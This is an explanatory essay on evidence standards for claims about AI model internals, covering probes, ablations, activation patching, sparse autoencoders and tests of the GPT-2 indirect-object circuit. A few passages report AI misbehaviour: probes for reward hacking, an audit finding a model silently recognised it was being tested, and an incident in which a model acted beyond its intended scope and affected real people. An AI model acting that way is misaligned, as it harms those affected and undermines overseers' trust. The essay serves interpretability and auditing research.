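# Evidence standards for claims about the internals of AI models: the case for requiring more than one method

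## Claims about model internals and the methods behind them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does from the computations inside it. Its results are claims about model internals, meaning what a part of the network represents or computes rather than what the network outputs. A paper may report that one layer of a language model encodes whether a sentence is true, or that a few dozen components together carry out a small grammatical task. There is no blueprint to check such a claim against. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only the training process and, in almost all cases, do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Sharkey and colleagues also regret that researchers in the field have often treated hypotheses about a network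 as conclusions.

Several researchers have proposed evidence standards, which are rules about the evidence needed before others accept a claim about model internals. Some of these proposals require more than one method, because each of the common methods can give a convincing result for the wrong reason.

### A sentence with two names

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it continues with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) chose this behaviour because it involves natural English but follows a simple rule, which is to name the person who is not doing the giving. They called the task indirect object identification, and it has become a standard test case for interpretability methods.

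GPT-2 small is a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of 768 numbers. These lists pass through 12 layers, and each layer computes something from the lists and adds the result to them. Each list is therefore a running total of what the layers have added so far, which researchers call the residual stream. One part of each layer works on every token position separately. The other part consists of 12 attention heads (144 across the whole model), which move information between positions. For instance, a head can take information about Mary from the stream at "Mary" and add it to the stream at the final word "to", where the model has to produce the next word. The numbers the network computes as it processes text, including the stream and the output of each head, are its activations.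 They differ from one input to the next, while the parameters are fixed after training.

After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. This score is the token's logit, and a standard formula turns logits into probabilities. The usual measure of the behaviour is the gap between the scores of the two names:

logit difference = logit("Mary") − logit("John")

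A positive logit difference means that the model gives Mary a higher probability than John, and zero means that the two are equally probable. Probabilities depend exponentially on logits, so Mary is e^(logit difference) times as probable as John. Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 sentences of this kind from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. The logit difference averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name was the more probable of the two in 99.3% of the sentences. Its probability averaged only 49%, because words other than names can also follow "gave a drink to".

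The logit difference ignores those other words. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend it because a component that raises the scores of both names equally does not affect it, so it isolates the choice between them. It also registers small contributions that would not change the model's top answer. However, an experiment that merely damages the model can lower the score of a wrong answer that was ahead, which raises the difference as if the experiment had restored the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two scores separately.

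A model's reported success rate can depend on how success is measured. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) counted GPT-2 small as successful only if the first word it generated was the right name, and it succeeded on 79.7% of their own 300 sentences. The 99.3% that Wang and colleagues reported for the same model measures something different.

### What four common methods do

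A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. In the running example, a researcher could record the residual stream at "to" for a few thousand sentences, label each sentence by whether the recipient is the first or second person mentioned, and train a probe to predict the label from the 768 numbers. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on sentences it was not trained on. If the probe is linear, it also gives a direction in activation space that corresponds to the property. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a probe can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the model's output, and they would use probes only to generate hypotheses.

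An ablation removes a component's contribution and measures the resulting change in behaviour, such as a drop in the logit difference. The researcher has to decide what to put in the component's place. Later parts of the network may depend on the component's average output, which is lost if it is set to zero, and Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results. They instead replaced each head's output with its mean over sentences with three unrelated names, like "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to", where no answer is right. This mean keeps what all such sentences have in common, including their grammar, but loses the information about which names have already appeared.

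Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another, using two sentences that differ in a chosen respect. Here the original is the clean sentence, and the changed sentence replaces its second half with "Mary gave a drink to", so that the right answer becomes "John". The researcher saves the activations from a run on the changed sentence, then runs the model on the clean sentence while overwriting the output of one head with the saved value. If the logit difference falls, that head carries something that differs between the two sentences. The researcher then repeats this for the other heads. Heimersheim and Nanda call this direction noising, and it tests whether a component is necessary, meaning that the behaviour breaks without it. The opposite direction, denoising, puts clean activations into the run on the changed sentence and tests whether they are sufficient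 to restore the behaviour. Both directions test only what varies between the two sentences. Mary and John appear in both, so this pair cannot be used to identify the components that make the model expect a name at all.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the model under study. They use it to find better units of analysis than single neurons and attention heads, which often respond to several unrelated things. The SAE learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary of candidate features. One widely used SAE for GPT-2 small has 24,576 features for activations of 768 numbers. For every token, it outputs a short list of active features and their strengths. A person or another language model later names each feature after reading the texts on which it is most active. Rewriting the activations this way loses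 information. Sharkey and colleagues report a test in which researchers inserted an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4. The model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

### Four strengths of claim

Papers describe the results of these methods with words like "represents", "controls" and "mechanism", and a reader cannot always tell how much the writer means. At least four claims, each stronger than the one before, are possible about the Mary and John sentence:

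1. Presence: the activations at "to" contain the information that Mary is the recipient.
2. Use: the model uses this information when it chooses between the two names.
3. Role: this attention head copies the recipient's name to the output.
4. Mechanism: GPT-2 small completes the sentence by this procedure in these components, and no other account fits.

A probe can show that information is present in a model's activations. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the limit of this evidence with a model that refuses harmful requests. If a classifier can predict refusal from a layer's activations, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. An earlier part of the network could be causing both the activations and the refusal.

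Moghadasi and Ghaderi found this gap between presence and use in the running example. They asked which SAE features were more active in the sentences where GPT-2 small failed. The feature that stood out most had an average strength of 10.28 in failures and 0.18 in successes, and its automatic label was "cryptographic keys". The model had failed on 42 of the 45 sentences in which the object changing hands was "the keys", compared with 19 of the other 255. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed the feature's contribution at every position in those 45 sentences, the number of correct answers fell from three to two. Accuracy should have recovered if the model was failing because it took door keys for encryption keys and this confusion disrupted its handling of the names.

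The feature was a good indicator of failure, but removing it fixed none of the failures. This refutes the claim that this particular feature was responsible. The model may still use the information, since nine other features separated failures from successes almost as well, and some of them may carry the same signal. The feature's prominence was also partly due to chance. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi repeated the analysis with five different random draws of sentences, it ranked first in only one.

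To support a claim of use, researchers have to intervene, by ablation or patching, and see the logit difference move. The finding applies to the sentences and kind of intervention they tested. A claim about a head's role needs more evidence, because several roles could explain the same fall in the logit difference. The head might copy Mary's name, or it might only steer a later head away from John. Wang and colleagues separated such possibilities by looking at what a head writes. They passed the activations at a name's position through the head's own parameters and checked whether that name was among the top five tokens in the result. It was in more than 95% of cases for the three heads they credited with copying names, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

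An ablation can also miss a component's role. Suppose two heads do the same job in parallel and either one is enough. Heimersheim and Nanda show that corrupting just one of them changes nothing, so a researcher who tests heads one at a time would dismiss both. A milder form of this occurs in real models, where backup heads partly take over when a main head is removed.

A claim about mechanism, such as the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for this task, must also rule out rival explanations. Joshi and colleagues argue that when ablating a circuit changes the behaviour, the result shows the effect of that ablation on the prompts tested. It does not yet show that the behaviour is located only in that circuit.

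### Standards, benchmarks and peer review

An evidence standard sets requirements for making a claim. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) propose a disclosure standard. It requires a paper to state whether its claim is causal and what strategy it uses to infer the cause from the experiment. The paper must also list its identification assumptions, which are the conditions that must hold for an experimental result to support the causal conclusion drawn from it. For patching, one such assumption is that overwriting a head does not activate a parallel route that was previously inactive. The paper must test at least one assumption and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed. Someone who wrote that a certain head copies Mary's name would have to do all of this for that head. Other standards could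 require particular results, such as agreement between two methods or a minimum effect.

Benchmarks score a method over many cases, ideally ones with known answers, rather than testing a single claim. Sharkey and colleagues describe benchmarks in which researchers compile a simple program into a network's parameters and check whether a tool recovers it. A high score is a reason to trust the tool on similar networks, but it does not establish that the tool is right about a particular attention head in GPT-2 small. A standard may well still require that the tool behind a claim has passed such a test.

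When a field has no shared standard of evidence, each peer reviewer applies their own. Lin and Liu examined ten interpretability papers, including the one by Wang and colleagues and others from NeurIPS and ICLR, two leading peer-reviewed machine learning conferences. Six discussed some of their assumptions, but none had a section setting them out. A paper can therefore pass review without meeting a requirement that Lin and Liu regard as basic to any causal claim. The omission is weak evidence of carelessness, since nobody had asked for such a section.

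### When others rely on the claim

A mistaken account of how GPT-2 small handles sentences about Mary and John wastes some of other researchers' time, but they can download the model and correct the error. By 2026, companies were using claims about model internals to make decisions and give explanations that affected people outside the field.

Monitoring is one such use. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) presents probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a test or scoring rule instead of doing the task. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, describes an internal signal that "accompanies" the behaviour. This is a claim that the signal is present, and the word "know" in the title implies more than that. Presence may be enough for an alarm. Sharkey and colleagues accept that a correlation can be acceptable if it still holds on the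 inputs the probe will be used on.

Evidence used in audits before release must meet a higher standard. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a new method that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers trained one copy of a model to put an activation into words and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from those words. Some of the resulting texts indicated that Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. The training rewards texts that allow a good reconstruction but does not directly reward accuracy. The researchers therefore checked their cases with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and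 changes to the prompt.

Companies also investigate incidents in this way. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, cites this inquiry as an example of investigations that often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Explaining an action in those terms is at least a claim of use, because it identifies the internal information that led to the action. A probe alone cannot support such a claim. Most readers have no access to the model's parameters and can judge the claim only by the evidence the investigators publish.

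## The theoretical case for requiring both correlational and causal evidence

Probes give correlational evidence because they only read a network's activations, while ablation and patching give causal evidence because they change those activations. Researchers in medicine and economics have worked on this difference for decades, and Joshi and colleagues apply the resulting theory to neural networks in a position paper for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, a hierarchy of causal questions with three rungs. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one.

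### Pearl's ladder applied to refusal

The bottom rung is association, which concerns whether two things occur together. Let h stand for the activations at one layer of a chatbot, and let y be 1 if the chatbot refuses a request and 0 if it complies. A researcher on this rung asks whether p(y | h) differs from p(y), that is, whether knowing the activations changes the probability of a refusal. If it does, the researcher can conclude only that refusal is decodable from that layer.

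The middle rung is intervention, in which the researcher sets the activations to a chosen value h′ and lets the rest of the network run. Pearl writes this as do(h = h′) to distinguish setting h from observing it. If p(y | do(h = h′)) differs from p(y), the edit changes how often the chatbot refuses on the prompts tested. This does not show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the edit will also work on a new jailbreak (a prompt written to get past a model's refusals).

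The top rung is the counterfactual, which is about a single case. For example, if the chatbot complied with a particular harmful prompt, the counterfactual question is which change to its activations would have made it refuse. The answer holds only for that run, and extending it to other prompts requires further assumptions about how the parts of the network interact.

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to name their estimand, the exact quantity that would answer their question. A probe's estimand is how well a property can be decoded, and an ablation's is how much a chosen score changes. A paper errs if it measures decodability but words its conclusion as if it had measured the effect of an ablation. Joshi and colleagues also looked for this mismatch in a pilot study of 50 papers.

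Their other central term is the equivalence class, the set of hypotheses that the available experiments cannot tell apart. They compare it to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet. In the refusal example, a probe cannot distinguish a network in which the probed layer drives refusal from one in which an earlier layer drives both the probed layer and refusal. An intervention can distinguish the two, but it leaves a smaller equivalence class of hypotheses that predict the same response to the edits tried so far.

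Joshi and colleagues place three common methods on the ladder and find that each supports less than researchers want from it:

- Sparse autoencoders are meant to recover the model's own unique set of concepts. Their training shows only that a sparse set of features reconstructs the activations well, which is associational, and other sets may do so about equally well.
- Automated feature descriptions are meant to name the concept behind a feature. A good score shows that the description predicts when the feature is active on new text. This is also associational, and it leaves open whether the feature has any effect.
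- Circuit discovery is meant to find the key cause of a behaviour. The effect of ablating a circuit is interventional evidence, but another circuit might pass the same test.

They put all three aims on the top rung, counterfactuals, which is debatable. Counterfactuals are hard in medicine because a doctor cannot both treat and not treat the same patient. They are easier in a network, which computes the same logits every time it processes the same prompt, so a researcher can rerun the prompt that got past the refusal, edit the activations and see what happens. Joshi and colleagues object that patching lacks the structural model that a true counterfactual requires, though they list as an open question when patching and true counterfactuals coincide. A rerun cannot settle a counterfactual about a concept, such as what the chatbot would have done had it taken the request to be harmful, because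 nobody knows which edit would change only that judgment.

Uniqueness does not fit the ladder well either. In an appendix, Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap between finding a circuit and showing it is the only one to alternatives that the evidence has not ruled out, rather than to a difference of rung. The equivalence class is therefore more useful than the ladder for judging a claim about model internals, because it requires the researcher to list the alternatives that remain.

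### Two small networks

Two toy networks, simple enough to check by hand, show how a probe and an ablation can each mislead. The first reads film reviews and produces a recommendation score. It has two internal units. One is 1 if the review is positive and 0 if it is negative, and the other is 1 if the review is long and 0 if it is short. The network computes

score = 3 × positive + 0 × long

Suppose a researcher tests it on 100 reviews: 45 long positive ones, 45 short negative ones, 5 short positive ones and 5 long negative ones. A probe on the internal units identifies review length with 100% accuracy. The length unit also predicts the score, because guessing 3 for long reviews and 0 for short ones is right 90 times out of 100. But replacing the length unit with its average of 0.5 changes no scores, because the network multiplies that unit by zero. Replacing the other unit with its average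 changes every score to 1.5.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives a physical analogy. If someone throws block letters that spell a word into a pond, a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but this would not be evidence that the pond represents the word.

In the second network, two units both record whether the review is positive, one from its wording and one from its star rating. They always agree, and the score is the larger of the two:

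score = max(wording, rating)

Half of the reviews are positive. The table gives the score after several interventions.

| Intervention | Positive review | Negative review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Set the wording unit to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Set the rating unit to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Set both units to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set the wording unit to its average, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Copy the wording unit from a positive review | 1 | 1 |

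Setting one unit at a time to zero would suggest that neither matters, although together they determine the whole score. The probe does better because it finds the information in both units. Other interventions also reveal the wording unit's influence. Copying in its value from a positive review raises the score of a negative one, and even setting it to 0.5 instead of 0 shows an effect.

So that particular ablation failed, but causal evidence in general can cope with redundancy. Millière and Buckner describe interventionism, an account of causation from the philosophy of science. It holds that one thing directly causes another if some possible intervention on the first changes the second while everything else stays fixed. By this definition, the wording unit directly causes the score, because changing the unit from 0 to 1 changes the score when the rating unit stays at 0.

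These examples count against the simplest rule, which is to accept that a network uses some information only if a probe succeeds and a single ablation has an effect. The rule correctly rejects the claim that the first network uses length, but it also rejects the true claim that the second network uses the wording of the review. Requiring two positive results reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. To limit false rejections, a standard would have to specify joint ablations or patches in both directions.

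### Criteria from philosophy and neuroscience

Philosophers of cognitive science have long asked when an internal state represents something, and many of them require both information and use. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned this into tests for language models, based on three criteria:

1. Information: the activations carry information about the property.
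2. Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
3. Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

A probe that predicts a property Z from a model's activations h on new inputs shows that h contains information about Z. Mutual information, I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), measures how much knowing h reduces uncertainty about Z, where H is uncertainty. The probe's average error puts an upper limit on the uncertainty that remains, so a good probe establishes a minimum amount of information. A bad probe doesn't show that the information is missing, because a better probe might exist.

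Harding's test for use is an unusually strict ablation. The edit must make every plausible probe for the property less certain while leaving probes for other properties roughly unchanged, whereas an ordinary ablation of an attention head removes everything the head contributes. If the edit misses one way of reading the property, the network may still read it that way, and the test gives a false negative. If the edit also damages information about another property, such as sentence structure, performance may drop for that reason, and the test gives a false positive.

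The output must also get worse in the expected way. After "the man with the children", a model might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing information about singular and plural moves these to 50% each, that is evidence that the model uses the information. A switch to "was" at 99% and "were" at 1% would not be such evidence, even if the new answer is worse, because the model still prefers the singular verb.

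The misrepresentation test concerns a model's failures. Harding imagines a model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, and a researcher who suspects that it has mistaken "waltzes" for a verb. If the researcher is right, pushing the activations towards "noun" should make the model more likely to accept the sentence. Removing the "cryptographic keys" feature from GPT-2 small was a rough version of this test, and it repaired none of the failures.

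*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the third criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone explain neither success nor failure. It also objects that criteria tied to one task make claims about representation less general. This disagreement matters less for an evidence standard than for a theory of representation, because a repaired failure is good causal evidence whether or not the definition of representation includes the possibility of error.

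Harding presents the full tests as an ideal that real experiments approximate, since nobody can train a probe for every property. Published work on Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on sequences of moves from the board game Othello, comes reasonably close to the basic pattern. Researchers found that probes could read the state of the board from the model's activations, but this did not show whether the model used that information. They then edited the activations the probes relied on. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), the edits worked and showed that the probes had found the model's own representation of the board.

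Beliefs are harder to test than board positions. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for treating an internal state as a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy means that what researchers decode is mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer. Coherence means that what they decode stays consistent when a sentence is rephrased, negated or combined with another. Uniformity means that the same decoding works across subjects, such as cities and numbers. Use means that the model relies on the state to produce its output, as one would expect of a belief.

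Accuracy, coherence and uniformity are all correlational criteria, and the failures that Herrmann and Levinstein report explain why they want all three. Other researchers had trained probes to tell true statements from false ones on data that contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after the probes had seen some negated sentences in training. A researcher can test coherence without knowing the truth. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way must be either even or odd, so a coherent probe should label exactly one of those claims true. But coherence alone is also too weak, because a probe that tracks what most Westerners believe may be nearly as coherent as one that tracks truth.

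Use is the least developed of the four. If a researcher flips the supposed truth signal and the model then gets true-or-false questions wrong, that is some evidence that the model was using it. But the right prediction generally depends on the model's goals. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs would help both an honest model and a deceptive one, though the two would behave quite differently. Researchers therefore need to specify what a belief should lead the model to do before they can treat an intervention's result as evidence for or against that belief.

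In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) argue that an explanation is still incomplete after researchers find a component with a causal effect. Neuroscientists knew for a long time where the brain processes speech, but they understood those areas better only after working out what steps the processing might involve.

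Their framework has four levels, which they illustrate with a model that completes "The capital of France is". The first is the task, here to return the attribute that belongs to a given subject and relation. The second is an algorithm for the task. For instance, the model might raise the scores of everything associated with France and everything associated with capitals, add them up and choose the highest. The third is the set of basic operations the algorithm uses, such as a memory that produces stored information when the input matches a pattern. The fourth is the part of the network that carries out each operation. Findings at one level restrict what can be true at the others, so an algorithm that needs an operation the network cannot perform is wrong, however well it predicts the answers.

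Vilas and colleagues also borrow the idea of a severe test, which would probably expose a hypothesis as false if it were false. By this standard, the probe doesn't test whether the first toy network uses length, because it scores 100% either way, and zeroing one unit of the second network doesn't test whether that unit is idle, because the network's score stays the same whether it is or not. A test's severity depends on the hypothesis being tested, which is a reason not to give methods a fixed ranking.

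### What the correlational part adds

Even if interventions rank above associations, a standard still needs probes, because an intervention shows only that a component matters, and a claim about model internals usually also says what the component stands for. Replacing the first unit of the film-review network turned every score into 1.5, but the evidence for calling it the "positive" unit is correlational, since it comes from the match between the unit's value and the reviews. In Harding's test for use, probes also define the intervention, because without them nobody could say what the edit had removed.

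Correlational evidence also shows whether the network ever does on its own what the researcher makes it do. Suppose the same network had a third unit, which it multiplies by 5 but which is 0 for all 100 reviews. Setting this unit to 1 raises every score by 5, a bigger effect than either of the other two units can produce, yet the unit plays no part in how the network scores these reviews. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point about steering, in which researchers add a chosen direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. A direction that reliably produces refusals gives researchers control over refusal, but it may not be the variable the model itself uses when it refuses.

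Correlational evidence can also make causal tests more practical. Redundant parts have to be ablated together, and the number of combinations grows quickly. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Probes can narrow the search to the heads that carry the relevant information.

Evidence about meaning can come from methods other than probes. A well-designed patch supplies some of it, because the two sentences differ in a known respect and the effect must come from that difference. Researchers can also look at what a component writes, as they did for the heads that copy names in GPT-2 small. The theory supports requiring evidence of both what a component stands for and what it does, and a rule of "one probe and one ablation" is a crude version of that requirement.

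### Rival accounts that survive both

A claim can have both correlational and causal evidence and still be wrong. Suppose all 50 positive reviews in the sample contain the word "great" and none of the 50 negative ones do. One researcher says the unit detects positive reviews, and another says it detects the word. A probe for either property scores 100%, and the same ablation supports both claims. Applying more methods to the same 100 reviews would not show which claim is right, but the researchers could find out by testing a few new reviews, such as one that calls the film a great disappointment.

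Joshi and colleagues describe the same problem with a feature that seems to represent honesty. If the honest texts in the comparison are also more formal, the feature may represent formality instead. They therefore apply the label to the feature together with the set of texts used to find it. Harding concludes that if no intervention can separate two properties, it may be indeterminate which one the activations represent.

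Rival explanations can also disagree about where in the model a computation happens. When a behaviour depends jointly on two directions in activation space, a probe or edit that treats them as a unit gives the same result whichever axes we choose to describe them, so it cannot justify assigning each direction its own meaning. Similarly, the same evidence can fit more than one whole circuit. An intervention rules out such alternatives only given certain assumptions, which is why Lin and Liu want papers to state those assumptions even when the measured effects are large.

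## Intervention tests that a circuit hypothesis is asked to pass

A circuit hypothesis makes predictions about many interventions because it divides a network into parts that matter for a behaviour and parts that do not. The best-known example is the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in 2022 for sentences like the one about Mary and John. Other researchers have since applied stricter tests to this circuit, and it fails several of them. They have also shown that the interventions themselves can give misleading results.

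### The circuit for Mary and John

The circuit contains 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues describe a procedure with three stages:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads find the earlier "John" and pass on its position. This signals that the name has occurred before.
2. At the final word "to", S-inhibition heads (the S stands for the subject, John) pick up the signal and make later heads pay less attention to John.
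3. Also at "to", name mover heads attend to the remaining name, Mary, and copy it to the output.

They found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching. This form of activation patching changes what a head sends directly to chosen later components, but not what it sends through other heads. Three heads, labelled the name movers, directly raised the score of the right name. Four others controlled where the name movers attended, and the tracing continued in this way back to the start of the sentence.

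Of the 26 heads, two are negative name movers, which lower the score of whichever name they attend to, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident. Another eight are backup name movers. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, these backup heads took over the copying, and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

The circuit also relies on parts of the model outside it. Besides attention heads, each layer has an MLP, which processes each token position separately. The researchers left all the MLPs running when they tested the circuit, and the model cannot do the task at all without the MLPs after the first layer.

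### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging their own circuit. Let M be the full model and C the circuit, which they run on its own by ablating every head outside it. F is the average logit difference over the test sentences. The circuit is faithful if this gap is small:

|F(M) − F(C)|

With made-up logit differences for three sentences, the calculation looks like this:

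| Sentence | Full model | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Average | 3.0 | 2.5 |

The gap between the averages is 0.5, a sixth of the model's 3.0, so the circuit recovers 83% of the behaviour. But the gaps on the individual sentences are 1.0, 2.0 and 0.5, which average 1.17, or 39% of 3.0. Averaging before measuring the gap lets the excess on sentence 1 offset the shortfalls on the other two.

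The real circuit's gap was 0.46 out of 3.56, a faithfulness of 87%, though this figure depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads had a gap of 0.1. The simpler circuit would be the better account if judged by faithfulness alone, even though it omits heads that the model can use for the task.

Completeness is meant to catch such omissions. For every set K of components in the circuit, removing K should affect the circuit and the full model alike, so this gap should also be small:

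|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

A faithful circuit can still leave out part of how the network works. In the film-review network, the score is the larger of two identical units, the wording unit and the rating unit. A circuit with only the wording unit is perfectly faithful. But if we set the wording unit to zero in both the circuit and the full network, the circuit gives a positive review a score of 0, while the full network still gives it 1 because the rating unit is intact.

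Nobody can test every K, since 26 heads alone have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers, and their circuit did well on both, while the simpler one did not. They then searched for bad cases by adding components to K one at a time, always choosing the one that increased the mismatch most. The mismatch reached as much as 3.09, almost as large as the logit difference they were trying to explain. Most of the sets found this way mixed heads of different classes, and the researchers could not say what the sets had in common.

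A circuit is minimal if every component v is needed in at least some circumstances. For each v there must be a set K that makes this difference large:

|F(C without K) − F(C without K and v)|

Allowing K keeps redundant parts, such as the two units of the film-review network, from failing the test. Every component of the 2022 circuit passed, but the threshold was low, since some components changed the result by only about 1% of the original logit difference.

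Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, it should struggle when both names are repeated. Adding "Mary had a good day" in the middle raised the share of sentences in which the model ranked John above Mary from 0.7% to 23.4%, while an extra mention of John lowered it to 0.4%. This supports the claim that one stage of the circuit detects duplicates, although they concede that someone could have found the weakness without the circuit.

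### Testing what the components compute

The three criteria concern which components matter. A circuit could meet all of them while the description of what each head does is wrong. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the organisation where Wang and colleagues had found their circuit, introduced a test that covers the description as well. It works as follows:

1. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a diagram of simple computations and matches each one to a part of the model.
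2. Starting from the output on some input, the researcher works backwards. For each part that should matter, the researcher picks at random another input on which the hypothesised computation has the same value, and uses the part's activation from there.
3. Parts that should not matter receive activations from random inputs.
4. After many such runs, the researcher compares the model's average performance with its normal performance. If the hypothesis is right, the two should be the same.

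Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and its position, though the position matters more. To test a claim that they pass on only the position, researchers can replace the heads' activations with those from a run on "When Alice and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ring to", where the repeated name also comes second. If the claim were right, the swap would not affect performance. Because the heads also carry the name, performance should drop, showing that the claim is incomplete.

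Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that judges whether brackets are balanced. Partial versions of the hypothesis recovered 88% and 84% of the model's performance, while the full version recovered 72%. The full version made more specific claims, which allowed more swaps, and a single run could combine up to 51 different inputs. A more detailed explanation can therefore score worse than a vague one even if it is closer to the truth.

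The other trial concerned induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts B after the next A. The simplest account of how a two-layer model does this recovered 35% of performance, and a revised account recovered 86%. Some of that gain reflects a better understanding of the heads, but the revisions also let information flow along more routes, which made the hypothesis easier to satisfy because it ruled out less.

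Causal scrubbing can also pass a false hypothesis. It cannot distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data. Negative name movers cause a different problem. They hurt performance only on sentences where copying the name is correct. If a hypothesis leaves them out, scrubbing scrambles their output, which can improve performance and hide the fact that the hypothesis is also missing something useful.

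At least one of the authors later lost confidence in the method's scores. The writer of one comment under the post did not know whether a low score means that an explanation is basically wrong or mostly right with minor gaps. In another comment, an author speaking only for himself wrote that the results led the team to stop working on interpretability a few months later. He gave three possible reasons why few others have built on the method: it is tedious to implement, it makes explanations look bad, and interpretability researchers are not very focused on checking whether their explanations are faithful.

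Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, object that causal scrubbing compares only final outputs and never directly checks the steps in between. Their alternative, published at ICML 2025, treats an explanation as a program with as many steps as the model has stages. It requires a translation from activations into readable values, and another one back. They then propose four axioms, which an explanation must satisfy on all but a small fraction ε of inputs:

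- Component equivalence: given the model's own state before a step, the explanation correctly predicts its state after that step.
- Prefix equivalence: run from the original input up to any step, the explanation still matches the model's state there.
- Component replaceability: substituting one step of the explanation for the matching stage of the model leaves the output unchanged.
- Prefix replaceability: substituting all the steps up to some point also leaves the output unchanged.

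The prefix axioms are needed because errors accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole chain could be wrong on up to 50%.

Palumbo and colleagues tested the axioms on a small transformer they had trained to decide whether a logical formula with up to five true-or-false variables can be satisfied. By their account, the first layer splits the formula into clauses, and 34 neurons in the second layer respond to particular settings of the variables. Their simple description of these neurons was wrong about at least one of them on roughly 31% of formulas, compared with 18% for their more detailed description. But substituting the simple description into the model changed the model's answer on 0.3% of formulas, compared with 1.3% for the detailed one. Someone comparing only the model's outputs would therefore have chosen the description that predicted the neurons less accurately.

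The axioms leave the researcher two important choices: how large ε may be and what counts as a match. Palumbo and colleagues re-examined a well-known explanation of a model that adds two numbers and takes the remainder after division by 113. The explanation matched the model perfectly when they treated internal states with the same effect on later steps as equal, but it failed on every input when they compared the values at one stage after rounding to one decimal place.

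### Statistical tests and fresh models

A figure like 87% or 72% needs a point of comparison. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, provided one by turning the ideal properties of a circuit into null hypotheses, which are assumptions that stand unless the data contradict them. Three strict tests assume that the circuit is ideal:

- Equivalence: on a random input, the circuit is about as likely to score above the full model as below it. With the tolerance they chose, it should score higher between 40% and 60% of the time.
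- Independence: after the circuit is gone, the score of the remaining network is statistically unrelated to the full model's score on the same input.
- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit has a larger effect than removing a useless one does in at least 90% of cases. To obtain useless connections, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and removed parts of those.

A circuit fails a test when the data contradict the assumption being tested. Shi and colleagues tested six circuits, including two that other researchers had built by compiling known programs into a network.

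| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, toy model | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Variable names in Python documentation, toy model | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Choosing a later year, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

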